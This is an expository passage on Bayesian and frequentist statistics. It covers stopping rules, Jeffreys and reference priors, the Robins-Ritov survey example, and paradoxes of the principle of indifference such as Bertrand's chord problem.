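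Some Bayesians try to explain why the persistent experimenter still bothers us. *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* argues that the outcomes an experiment could produce matter to Bayesians when they choose a test, but not once they have the result. A Bayesian can therefore refuse to fund an experiment with a bad stopping rule and still analyze its data without adjusting for that rule. Gelman, commenting on Mayo's 2013 post, gives stopping rules a larger role. He accepts the likelihood principle for inference within a model if the decision to stop depends only on the observed data, but he doesn't accept it for checking the model. Checking involves simulating the data sets that the model predicts, and the analyst has to know when each simulated experiment would end.

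### Two priors for one coin

Objective Bayesians have trouble on both sides of this argument. A widely used rule, due to the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, bases the prior on how much information the planned experiment is expected to give at each value of the parameter. That makes the prior depend on the plan. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that for a single parameter, a stopping rule multiplies the ordinary Jeffreys prior by the square root of the expected number of observations. Ben should expect more tosses if tails are rare, so his prior leans further towards heads:

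$$p_{\text{Anna}}(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}, \qquad p_{\text{Ben}}(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{(1-\theta)\sqrt{\theta}}.$$

If Anna and Ben follow Jeffreys' rule, then after nine heads and three tails Anna's posterior probability of a bias towards tails is 0.039 and Ben's is 0.025. The same tosses lead them to different conclusions because they had different plans, and Bayesians find this dependence on plans absurd in p-values. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes the same situation in particle physics. One physicist records 100 events and finds that 10 pass a detector's selection, while another keeps recording until 10 pass and happens to need 100. The lectures mention the clash between Jeffreys' rule and the likelihood principle as an "amusing sidebar".

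The statisticians George Box and George Tiao accepted in 1973 that the two designs should lead to different inferences, and Berger and Wolpert objected that this violates the likelihood principle. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) supports Box and Tiao's view. It finds that posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies much better when each design uses its own Jeffreys prior, and presents this as evidence against the likelihood principle. This evidence will persuade only people who already think that performance over repetitions matters.

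An objective Bayesian who agrees with Box and Tiao can no longer dismiss stopping rules as the experimenter's private intentions. Ben's prior also doesn't provide the $1/k$ guarantee. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) stresses that the guarantee requires a proper prior, and Ben's rises so steeply as $\theta$ approaches 1 that its total is infinite. Using Anna's prior for every design would restore both the likelihood principle and the guarantee, but Jeffreys' rule would no longer be the reason for choosing it.

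Objective Bayesians also cannot easily claim the protection that sincere believers have. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use Anna's prior whether they would accept a bet based on it. They would win 11 cents if the coin's chance of heads was within one percentage point of 0 or 100%, and lose a dollar if it was within one point of 50%. The bet is favourable under the prior, but most of them refused it.

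## A survey with known sampling rates: whether sincere priors fail in large problems

Bayesians may ignore two parts of a study's design: its stopping rule and each person's probability of being included in a survey. The biostatistician James Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov argued in 1997 that ignoring these probabilities can lead to a badly wrong answer, and their example has become a standard objection to subjective Bayesianism.

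*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simplified version. Suppose an insurer wants to know what share of its members would say yes to some question. It has a long list of traits $X$ for each member, such as age, occupation and medical history. Asking is expensive, so a computer selects members at random, choosing a member with traits $X$ with probability $\pi(X)$. The insurer knows these sampling rates because it chose them, but it doesn't know $\theta(X)$, the probability that someone with traits $X$ would say yes.

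### Weighting the answers

Suppose the insurer starts with 10,000 members. Half have traits that give them a sampling rate of 75%, and 80% of this half would say yes. The other half have a rate of 25%, and only 20% of them would say yes. The true share who would say yes is therefore 50%. On average, the computer gets 3,750 answers from the first half, of which 3,000 are yes, and 1,250 from the second, of which 250 are yes, so 65% of the 5,000 answers are yes.

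A frequentist corrects this by dividing each yes by the sampling rate of the person who gave it. A yes from someone with a 25% rate counts as four, because about three similar people went unasked. The corrected total is 3,000/0.75 + 250/0.25 = 5,000, which is 50% of the members. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If $R_i$ is 1 when the computer asks member $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimate is

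$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}.$$

A member contributes $1/\pi(X)$ if the computer asks them and they say yes, and nothing otherwise. The probability that they are asked and say yes is $\pi(X)\theta(X)$, so their expected contribution is $\theta(X)$. Calculating the contributions doesn't require knowing how the traits affect the answers.

If no sampling rate is below $\delta$, every contribution lies between 0 and $1/\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, then implies that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the error is at most

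$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\delta^2}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

For 10,000 members, a lowest sampling rate of 25% and 95% confidence, this is 0.054. At least 95% of such surveys would come within 5.4 percentage points of the truth, however complicated the link between traits and answers is.

### Why a Bayesian may have to ignore the rates

Each member contributes this factor to the likelihood:

$$\pi(X)^{R}\,(1-\pi(X))^{1-R}\;\theta(X)^{RY}\,(1-\theta(X))^{R(1-Y)}.$$

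The parts containing $\pi$ are known numbers, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem, just as 220 and 55 did for Anna and Ben. The sampling rates therefore affect the posterior only if learning them would change the Bayesian's prior beliefs about $\theta$.

This would do little harm if the answers revealed $\theta$ directly. But 30 yes-or-no traits have more than a billion combinations, and if all are equally common, 10,000 members will probably all have different combinations. For almost every combination, the posterior is then the same as the prior, unless the Bayesian assumes some connection between combinations.

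One such assumption is that the combinations are exchangeable. The Bayesian then learns about the unasked members from the ones who answered, and estimates about 65%, with a 95% range from about 64% to 66%. The estimate is 15 points too high, and a larger survey would only narrow the range around the wrong number. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that the error of an estimate like this approaches the covariance between $\theta$ and $\pi$ divided by the average sampling rate, which here is 0.075/0.5 = 0.15.

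A Bayesian could also assume that people with similar traits give similar answers. Robins and Wasserman reply that this helps when there are few traits. With very many traits, the Bayesian would have to assume so much similarity that the assumption would bias the estimate.

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate that ignores $\pi$ can be uniformly consistent. An estimate is uniformly consistent if a single sample size is large enough to make a serious error improbable in every population the model allows. Unlike the misleading priors of Diaconis and Freedman, a Bayesian's prior here may lead to the truth once enough people with every combination of traits have answered. But *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) concedes that this could take an exponentially large sample.

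The dispute is only about method. Both sides agree that the computer gives some people a 25% probability of being asked, though they may call that probability a chance, a frequency or a degree of belief.

### The heart expert

A Bayesian might object that nobody would sincerely ignore the sampling rates. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, respond with a hypothetical case. An insurer wants to know how many of its patients will have a heart attack next year, and has recorded 300 possible risk factors for each. An epidemiologist has already followed 5,000 patients, deliberately including more of those who seemed at high risk. The insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to analyse the results. The expert believes the sampling rates are probably higher for patients at higher risk, because the epidemiologist has read the literature.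 But seeing the exact rates wouldn't change the expert's opinion of anyone's risk, because the rates are based only on the judgement of the epidemiologist, who knows less than the expert.

Robins and Ritov argued that any Bayesian can reach the same position by questioning the epidemiologist thoroughly about heart attacks. Once the Bayesian knows everything the epidemiologist does about risk, the sampling rates add no information.

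The argument is valid, but the questioning would have to cover the epidemiologist's opinion of every combination of 300 risk factors. Someone who had heard all that would already know roughly what they could have learned about risk from the rates, and would have put it into their prior. The argument therefore doesn't support ignoring the rates without that questioning. The epidemiologist does have good reason to ignore them, but the resulting estimate depends heavily on the epidemiologist's opinions, since 5,000 patients are far too few to check the risk for every combination.

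### Ritov's case against sincere priors

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, extends the objection to seven examples. He distinguishes subjective Bayesians, whose priors are their beliefs before seeing the data, from formal Bayesians, who choose a prior because it is convenient or gives good estimates. He accepts that formal Bayesians have good procedures for most of these problems, but argues that a sincere subjective Bayesian will fail.

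In his version of the survey, someone chose the sampling rates to save money on a different survey, so the Bayesian has no reason to connect them with the answers. Even a slight accidental connection can then bias an estimate that ignores the rates. Suppose 52% of the members with a 75% sampling rate would say yes, and 48% of those with a 25% rate. The unweighted average of 5,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for a refined version of the weighted estimate. But the unweighted average is also one point too high on average, and surveying a million people would not reduce that bias.

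Bayesians can point to a reassuring theorem, and Ritov proves a version of it. If some method is uniformly reliable in a problem, a Bayesian's posterior will settle near the truth for nearly all possibilities, as weighted by that Bayesian's own prior. Ritov thinks this offers little reassurance when there are very many unknowns, because two priors that look alike can give nearly all their probability to sets of possibilities that hardly overlap. To adapt his example, suppose someone thinks that 25 million unknown numbers come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This person is practically certain that the numbers' average is within 0.001 of zero, while someone who puts the mean of the curve at 0.002 is practically certain that it isn't. Few people have opinions precise enough to choose between these priors.

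His other main theorem concerns the integral of a distribution's squared density, $\int f^2(x)\,dx$, which measures how concentrated the distribution is. If the density is fairly rough, a frequentist can estimate this integral much more accurately than the density itself, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A Bayesian has to average $f^2$ over the posterior, and small errors in many parts of the curve then add up instead of cancelling. Ritov takes a known curve, adds many small bumps that may each go up or down, and proves that no single prior over the resulting curves does well for a whole family of such integrals. At one level of roughness he allows, collecting 100 times as much data cuts the frequentist's error by a factor of 10 and the Bayesian's worst error by a factor of only about 2.5.

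A Bayesian can match the frequentist by designing a separate prior for each integral, but then the prior depends on which integral is being estimated. In a similar example about adding up many small unknown quantities, Ritov describes a prior that works and leaves readers to decide "what world view is represented by this prior". In regressions with far more variables than observations, the priors that work also depend on the sample size. Ritov doesn't see how receiving a million observations instead of the expected thousand could change what someone believed beforehand.

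Defenders of Bayesian methods often cite Abraham Wald's result that every admissible procedure is Bayesian for some prior or a limit of such procedures. A procedure is admissible if no other does at least as well in every case and better in some. Ritov accepts the result but replies that the prior may have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. De Finetti could answer that he measured beliefs by the bets people accept, so a person who acts on a prior has the beliefs it describes. But this defence fails for someone who uses different priors for different questions about the same data. That person may set two prices for the same ticket, and a bookmaker can then make a Dutch book against them.

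Robins and Wasserman had made a similar complaint about the economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel laureate in their paper's title. Sims had suggested keeping only the number $R_iY_i/\pi(X_i)$ for each member and doing a Bayesian analysis of those numbers, which gives nearly the same result as weighting. Robins and Wasserman found it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They called adjusting a Bayesian analysis until it behaves well by frequentist standards "frequentist pursuit". They saw nothing wrong with the practice, but asked why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimate was already available.

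### Having no opinion about a link

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives what seems the best Bayesian reply. Linero studies the selection bias, which is the difference between the average answer of the people asked and the average for everyone. Two long lists of numbers drawn independently will almost certainly be nearly uncorrelated. Similarly, a prior that treats $\theta$ and $\pi$ as independent usually implies near certainty that the selection bias is close to zero. In one of Linero's regression models, going from 100 traits to 10,000 makes the prior for the selection bias ten times narrower, even though measuring more traits shouldn't make anyone more confident that the people asked are typical.

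Ritov's subjective Bayesian knows of no link between sampling rates and answers, which is different from being nearly certain that there isn't one. A sincere prior should usually leave room for a link. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* mentions a familiar one from telephone surveys. Old people often answer the phone and young people don't, so anything more popular with the old will look too popular. Linero recommends using the sampling rate to help predict the answer, and defends this on Bayesian grounds rather than by its performance over repetitions.

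Ritov partly anticipates this reply. He allows that an honest Bayesian might assume a weak link, but says that reproducing the weighted estimate requires a much stronger link than anybody believes in. But a weak link is enough in the example with 52% and 48%. Suppose the Bayesian expects the difference between the two groups' shares of yes answers to be zero, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. After 5,000 answers, the Bayesian would on average estimate the four-point difference at about 3.6 points, and the error in the overall share would fall from one point to about 0.1. Ritov's objection is stronger when the sampling rates vary continuously and some are close to zero, because very few answers come from the people with the lowest rates.

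*On that example of Robins and Ritov* proposes another solution. Its author, a Bayesian who doubts that committed subjective Bayesians exist, leaves the sampling rates out of the prior and introduces them later, when using the posterior to simulate new surveys. The result is close to the weighted estimate. But Robins and colleagues insist that the posterior for $\theta$ already determines the posterior for the population average, so a strict Bayesian needs a reason to replace that answer with the one from simulation.

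### How much the guarantee is worth

The frequentist's guarantee covers every conceivable population, including ones that nobody thinks plausible, and weighting can make estimates less accurate when sampling rates and answers are unrelated. Datta and Polson simulated surveys of 100 people with sampling rates from 1% to 99% and no connection between rates and answers. When the probabilities of a yes ranged from 10% to 90%, a Bayesian estimate that ignored the rates had about a fifth of the mean squared error of the simple weighted estimate, and half that of the refined version. When they linked the answers to the rates, the Bayesian estimate was too high, by about five percentage points according to their formula.

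They also retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of typical size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random sampling, and gives Sambo a 99% probability of selection and the other 49 elephants equal shares of the remaining 1%. If Sambo is selected, the weighted estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the largest elephant, Jumbo, is selected, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the herd's true weight, but each one is far too low or far too high.

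The guarantee for the insurer's survey excludes such cases by requiring a minimum sampling rate. If the lowest rate were 1% instead of 25%, Hoeffding's bound on the error for 10,000 people would be 1.36, which is useless for estimating a share between 0 and 1. An analyst would then have to judge which populations are plausible, and a prior is one way to do so.

When no sampling rate is very low, the guarantee adds little error. In the example with rates of 75% and 25%, it raised the standard error only from 0.7 to 0.8 points. Randomised trials can often avoid very low rates, because the researchers set the probability that each patient gets the treatment. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) emphasises that knowing these probabilities guarantees that an unbiased estimate exists. A Bayesian who ignores them needs to be very sure that they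 are unrelated to how patients respond. Robins and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a subjective Bayesian makes the decision but sees only a summary of each patient's traits that depends on the known probabilities.

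## A factory of unknown cubes: whether the evidence fixes a single prior

Objective Bayesians, like frequentists, distrust sincere priors. They agree with de Finetti that a probability is a degree of belief, but they object that people can be coherent and still believe almost anything. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, imagines someone who knows that a coin is symmetrical and has landed heads in about half of its earlier tosses. A strict subjectivist has to accept any probability from 0 to 1 that this person gives to heads on the next toss. If two scientists with the same evidence can report 1% and 99% without either making a mistake, a reader learns little about the coin from either report.

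Few people defend such a pure form of subjectivism. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, tries to show its appeal, but notes that even Ramsey and de Finetti shied away from it. Still, anyone who calls the 1% unreasonable needs a rule that excludes it.

Jaynes thought consistency fixed a single prior. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973), he held that if we have the same state of knowledge in two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (Berger, 2006) gives more practical reasons for using objective priors. Scientists come to statisticians largely for objective validation of their work, and most scientists in a drug trial work for the company that wants to sell the drug. Experts also find it hard to say what their priors are. Berger once worked on a fuel-economy model with about 3,000 unknown quantities, and before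 the engineers were trained, their priors almost never overlapped.

### Three norms

Williamson's objective Bayesianism requires degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms, to fit known frequencies and other evidence, and otherwise to be as non-committal as possible. He later named these norms probability, calibration and equivocation.

Suppose a coin's symmetry suggests a probability of 0.50 for heads, its record of 47 heads in 100 tosses suggests 0.47, and the mint reports a frequency of 0.45 for its coins. Calibration requires a degree of belief between 0.45 and 0.50. Equivocation then selects 0.50, the most even division between heads and tails in that range. (Williamson applies this norm through the maximum entropy rule.)

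Evidence comes first when the norms conflict. Williamson borrows an example from Jacob Bernoulli in which one of three ships has sunk. Someone who knows nothing else should give each ship a 1/3 probability of being the one that sank, but someone who remembers that one ship was rotten, badly equipped and under an inexperienced captain should not.

Many Bayesians accept the first two norms and reject the third. Williamson concedes that the evidence can't support the non-committal belief more than the others consistent with it, since they all fit equally well. His main argument is caution. If a patient has either flu or meningitis and nothing indicates which, a doctor who gives meningitis a probability of zero will ignore a deadly possibility. That is a good argument against zero, but a probability of 10% would also make a careful doctor test for meningitis, so caution doesn't single out 50%.

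Equivocation also depends on vocabulary. Someone whose only relevant word is "colourful" gives a book a 1/2 probability of not being colourful. Someone who asks separately whether the book is red, blue or green gives it a 1/8 probability of being none of them. If "colourful" just means red, blue or green, these are the same possibility. Someone who switches from the first vocabulary to the second can keep the 1/2 by writing down how the words relate, but two people who start with different vocabularies will still disagree. Williamson accepts this and argues that a choice of language embodies knowledge about the world.

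### Side, area or volume

The same problem arises with numbers. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes, and we know only that their sides are between 0 and 1 centimetre long. What is the probability that the next cube's side is less than half a centimetre?

The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 unit, the probability that a cube's side is below 1/2 depends on which quantity we spread our belief evenly over. Spreading it over side length gives 1/2. But a side below 1/2 means a face area below 1/4 and a volume below 1/8, so spreading it over area gives 1/4 and over volume gives 1/8. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres and gets the same conflict between 1/2 and 1/8. Van Fraassen regards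 it as settled that the principle does not assign probabilities uniquely.

An objective Bayesian might reply that length is more basic than area or volume. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, adapts a puzzle of von Mises's to block this kind of reply. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. If we spread our belief evenly over the first ratio, the probability that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3, but if we spread it evenly over the second, it is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so neither can be more basic.

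### Straws on a circle

Jaynes thought the principle could still work if we applied it to whole problems instead of events. His main example was a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone draws a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

A chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If all distances of the midpoint from the centre are equally probable, the probability of such a chord is 1/2. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area. If the chord's two ends are chosen at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3, because when one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other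 must fall on the opposite third of the circumference.

Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on either. Someone who draws a smaller circle inside the first, and considers only the straws that cross it, faces the same problem again. Along with symmetry under rotation, this means that the probability of a midpoint within a distance $r$ of the centre of a circle of radius $R$ must have the form

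$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

for some positive number $q$. This excludes the method that gives 1/3. The answer 1/2 corresponds to $q=1$ and 1/4 to $q=2$. Jaynes then moved the circle slightly to one side. If the straws' midpoints are spread evenly over the area of the first circle, the same straws can't have evenly spread midpoints in the second. Only $q=1$ gives the same distribution for both circles, so the answer is 1/2.

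Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with it. Jaynes argued that any other distribution would differ between neighbouring circles, and that a person who can't reliably hit one circle lacks the skill to produce such differences. He did not claim that ignorance makes straws fall in a certain way.

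Drory (2015) disputes the common view that these symmetries determine a unique answer. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) explains that, for Drory, moving the circle involves the experiment itself and not just an observer's point of view, so the argument relies on a particular way of throwing straws. Drory's alternative is to impale the straws on darts. If, for example, a dart is equally likely to land anywhere inside the circle and its straw is equally likely to point in any direction, the chord exceeds the triangle's side about 61% of the time.

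Jaynes could answer that such a thrower is skilled enough to always hit the circle. But then his value of 1/2 depends on knowing that the thrower is unskilled and the straws are long, and "at random" doesn't imply either. Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that the answer depends on the size of the circle relative to the length of the straws. The result that matches indifference occurs only in a limit that no experiment can reach.

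We can make a similar argument for the cubes by changing units. If people who measure in inches and people who measure in centimetres should use the same form of prior, its density must be proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the side. This prior gives the same answer whether we work with side, area or volume. But its integral over sides from 0 to 1 is infinite, so we have to assume a smallest cube. If the smallest side is 0.01, the probability that the side is below 1/2 is 85%. If it is 0.001, the probability is 90%, and it approaches 100% as the smallest side approaches zero.

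### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

Jaynes conceded in 1973 that the water-and-wine problem might have no solution, because its statement leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every symmetry. Norton notes that Jaynes's final book, published in 2003, omits this admission, although nobody had found a solution by then.

Norton thinks the difficulty is general. Suppose we know only that a quantity $x$ lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well describe it by $y = 1-x$, about which we know equally little. If the same distribution should describe both, then $x$ has a 50% probability of being below 1/2. But we could also define $y$ by

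$$(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2 = 1,$$

which again treats $x$ and $y$ alike. As $x$ rises, $y$ falls, and they are equal at about 0.293. So $x$ is below 0.293 exactly when $y$ is above it, and if they have the same distribution, $x$ must have a 50% probability of being below 0.293. The range from 0.293 to 0.5 is left with a probability of zero. Norton proves that two requirements like these together give every small range a probability of zero, which no probability distribution can do.

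He concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, $I$, in every statement that might be true or false. "The side is below 1/2", "the side is below 1/4" and "the side is not below 1/2" all get $I$. The value $I$ can't be a number that obeys the addition rule, so the contradictions disappear.

This seems a better description of knowing nothing than any of the three priors for the cubes. But $I$ provides no betting price and no starting point for Bayes' theorem. A subjectivist can accept this conclusion, because a personal prior describes an opinion and needn't represent ignorance. An objective Bayesian who hoped to derive a prior from ignorance has to find another basis for it. Norton is glad that many statisticians now speak more modestly of priors constructed by a formal rule.

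### Jeffreys' rule

The best-known formal rule is the one that gave Anna and Ben different priors for the same coin. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data distinguish a value of a parameter $\theta$ from nearby values:

$$I(\theta) = E\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p(x\mid\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. If someone describes the same quantity by a different variable $\phi$, the chain rule gives

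$$\sqrt{I(\phi)} = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|.$$

A probability density changes by the same factor, $|d\theta/d\phi|$, when we change the variable. If one person applies the rule to side and another applies it to volume, they therefore end up with the same beliefs about the cube.

We can't apply Jeffreys' rule to the cubes until we know how they will be measured. Suppose the factory uses a ruler whose errors have the same spread for every cube. The Fisher information is then the same for every side length, so Jeffreys' prior is uniform over the side, and the probability of a side below 1/2 is 1/2. If the factory instead weighs the cubes on a scale whose errors have the same spread for every weight, the prior is uniform over volume and the probability is 1/8. The choice between 1/2 and 1/8 depends on the measuring instrument, which has no effect on the sizes of the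 cubes.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1979 that invariance rules like this conflict with Bayesian updating. In the factory, an inspector who uses the ruler first starts with the uniform prior over sides, then updates on the ruler's reading and on the scale's. An inspector who uses the scale first starts with the uniform prior over volumes. They finish with the same two readings but different posteriors, even though the order of the evidence shouldn't matter to a Bayesian.

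How much this matters depends on the precision of the readings. Suppose the combined likelihood from both readings is a bell curve centred on a side length of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the first inspector gives a 50% probability to a side length below 0.5, and the second about 35%. If the standard deviation is 0.01, they give 50% and about 48%.

Berger replies that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, and that the natural frame in statistics is the model of how the data arise. He thinks objectivity requires violating the likelihood principle, but says the violations are usually tiny in practice. This is a reasonable defence of Jeffreys' rule as a convention, but it means giving up the claim that our evidence about the cubes determines what to believe about them.

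### Reference priors

Jeffreys' rule works well for one unknown, but Berger (2025) notes that it has counterexamples when there are several. Many objective Bayesians now prefer reference priors, which the Spanish statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979 and later developed with Berger. A reference prior is the one from which we would expect to learn the most if we repeated the experiment indefinitely. More precisely, it maximizes the average difference between the posterior and the prior, using a measure from information theory. With a single unknown, this is usually Jeffreys' prior.

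When a problem has several unknowns, the reference prior depends on which one the analyst wants to study. Suppose a drug's effects vary between patients, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reference prior for studying $\mu$ differs from the one for studying the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. But $\mu$ is positive exactly when $\mu/\sigma$ is positive, so an analyst who uses both priors can assign two different probabilities to the same statement. Berger answers that the frame of reference must include the goal of the analysis. De Finetti would object that the analyst has set two different prices for the same bet.

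Bernardo doesn't claim that everyone must believe the reference posterior. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, call his position moderate because he expects analysts to have their own priors too. The reference posterior shows what someone could conclude if their prior information were minimal compared with what the experiment could provide. Other scientists can compare it with the analyst's personal conclusion.

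There is also good evidence that such priors work as methods. The psychiatrist Mossman asked Berger how to estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease when the disease's prevalence and the test's two error rates are uncertain. Berger suggested Jeffreys' priors. In simulations of three cases, with each of the three rates estimated from 20 people, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. In one case, the intervals from a standard frequentist method missed it only 0.2% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The coverage of the Jeffreys intervals is impressive by frequentist standards, but it doesn't make the priors anyone's degrees of belief.

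### Priors that don't add up to one

Jeffreys' and reference priors are often improper, like Ben's prior for the coin. They can produce the marginalisation paradox, which Dawid and two colleagues described in 1973. Berger gives an example with a correlation $\rho$ between two measurements, such as height and weight. Anna analyses the full data using a highly recommended improper prior for the five unknowns, which are the two averages, the two spreads and $\rho$. Her posterior for $\rho$ depends on the data only through the sample correlation $r$. Ben hears only the value of $r$, whose probability depends only on $\rho$. A theorem from 1962 implies that no prior for $\rho$ would give him Anna's posterior. This seems paradoxical because Ben knows everything in the data that her posterior depends on.

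If Anna's prior were proper, Ben could use the part of it that concerns $\rho$, and they would agree. With an improper prior, ignoring data that seem irrelevant can change the conclusion. Berger finds the example surprising because Anna's 95% range has exactly 95% coverage. The reference prior for $\rho$ avoids the paradox.

Objective priors can also lead to bets that lose on average. Suppose an instrument gives a reading $x$ of an unknown quantity $\theta$, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Berger says that almost any objective approach gives a probability of 1/2 to $\theta$ being below $x$, whatever the reading. A gambler can exploit this by betting at even odds that $\theta$ is below $x$ when the reading is positive, and above $x$ when it is negative. The gambler wins more than half the time for every value of $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1, the gambler wins 66% of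 the time, but the advantage becomes tiny when $\theta$ is far from zero.

Berger concludes that betting coherence is too strict a requirement when the goal is to communicate information. This is plausible if the 1/2 only summarises the reading. But someone who calls it a degree of belief should explain why they would refuse to bet on it.

### The subjectivists reply

In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein (2006) compares two experiments with the same data. Joan claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she is right about nine of ten cups. Harry claims that extrasensory perception lets him predict coin flips, and he is right about nine of ten flips. Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan but not by Harry.

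Suppose anyone who isn't guessing has a success rate between 50% and 100%, with all values equally likely. Nine successes then favour a real ability over guessing by about 18 to 1. If we started out 50% confident that Joan has a real ability, we should now be about 95% confident. If we gave Harry a one in a million chance of having one, we should now give him about one in 54,000. If we used the same automatic prior for both, we would ignore most of what we know about tea and coins.

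Goldstein says that an "objective" analysis replaces the real question with an easier one, such as what someone new to this planet would conclude from Harry's results. He wants statisticians to report the range of posteriors that follow from the reasonable priors in the scientific community. He considers a case proven if the evidence should convince everyone who holds one of those priors. This is a good answer to the complaint that a personal prior is useless to other people. However, somebody must decide which priors are reasonable, and coherence alone doesn't exclude the person who starts at 99% for Harry.

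Other subjectivists were less patient with Berger. Joseph Kadane (2006) complained that the objectivists' principles contradict each other. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, wrote of "the fruitless search for the objective prior". O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called the approach a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted to choosing inflammatory words.

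Berger had already conceded that he didn't think a completely coherent objective method was attainable, and he considers both objective and subjective Bayesian analysis indispensable. But he argues that subjective analysis is coherent only as an ideal. A full prior for even one quantity requires infinitely many exact judgements, and an expert with three hours to spare can make only a few, so the statistician fills in the rest with a convenient curve. If the expert divided the three hours among all five unknowns in the correlation problem, their prior for $\rho$ would almost certainly differ from the one they would give after spending the whole time on $\rho$.

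### Mayo and Williamson

Frequentists have their own complaints about this compromise. In *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, Mayo describes an exchange with Williamson at an online forum in May 2021, where she argued that default priors sacrifice the main attractions of being Bayesian. These priors don't express anyone's beliefs and may not be probabilities. They are meant to let the data dominate, whereas Bayesians often praise priors for bringing background knowledge into an analysis. Because the prior can change with the experiment, the analyst also no longer learns by continual updating.

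Williamson agreed with these criticisms of default priors, but thought they supported his own approach. He had long denied that learning from data is entirely a matter of applying Bayes' theorem. He thought people who get new evidence should apply the three norms again to everything they now know. This avoids Seidenfeld's conflict by dropping the requirement to always update by Bayes' theorem.

Mayo also asked Williamson how he would deal with reference classes. He replied that an estimate for a narrower class usually rests on less data and is therefore less precise, and that choosing between the narrow and the broad class depends partly on personal judgement. He added that the same evidence can sometimes leave more than one conclusion open. In 2005 he had written that his norms left no room for subjective choice. With this concession, he differs from a subjectivist mainly in how much choice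 he allows.

### Are significance tests any more objective?

Sprenger defends subjective Bayesians by arguing that frequentist significance tests have the same faults that critics find in personal priors. The critics say that these priors prevent scientists from agreeing on what the data show, let values influence the results, and leave no standard procedure to follow. In a significance test, the researcher must choose which departures from the hypothesis count. The researcher must also decide before the experiment how large an effect is plausible, because that decision determines how much data to collect.

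Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 100 times and tests whether it is fair at the 5% level, counting departures in both directions. The test will detect a bias about 98% of the time if the coin's chance of heads is 70%, but only about 46% of the time if it is 60%. Whether 100 tosses are enough depends on which bias the researcher considers plausible, so people with different opinions about coins will plan different experiments.

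Sprenger adds that a significance test can count against a hypothesis but never for it. A researcher who wants to show that a drug is safe, or that some factor doesn't contribute to global warming, can report only a failure to find an effect. The threshold for significance is also a choice, and it differs greatly between psychology and particle physics.

The charge doesn't seem to apply equally to both sides. A journal can fix the threshold and require researchers to register their plans, and everyone who runs the same test on the same data will then get the same p-value. But this doesn't help an objective Bayesian much, because formal rules for priors leave the choice of model open. Berger acknowledges that such choices typically affect the answer much more than the prior does.

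## A die with a known average: the maximum entropy rule

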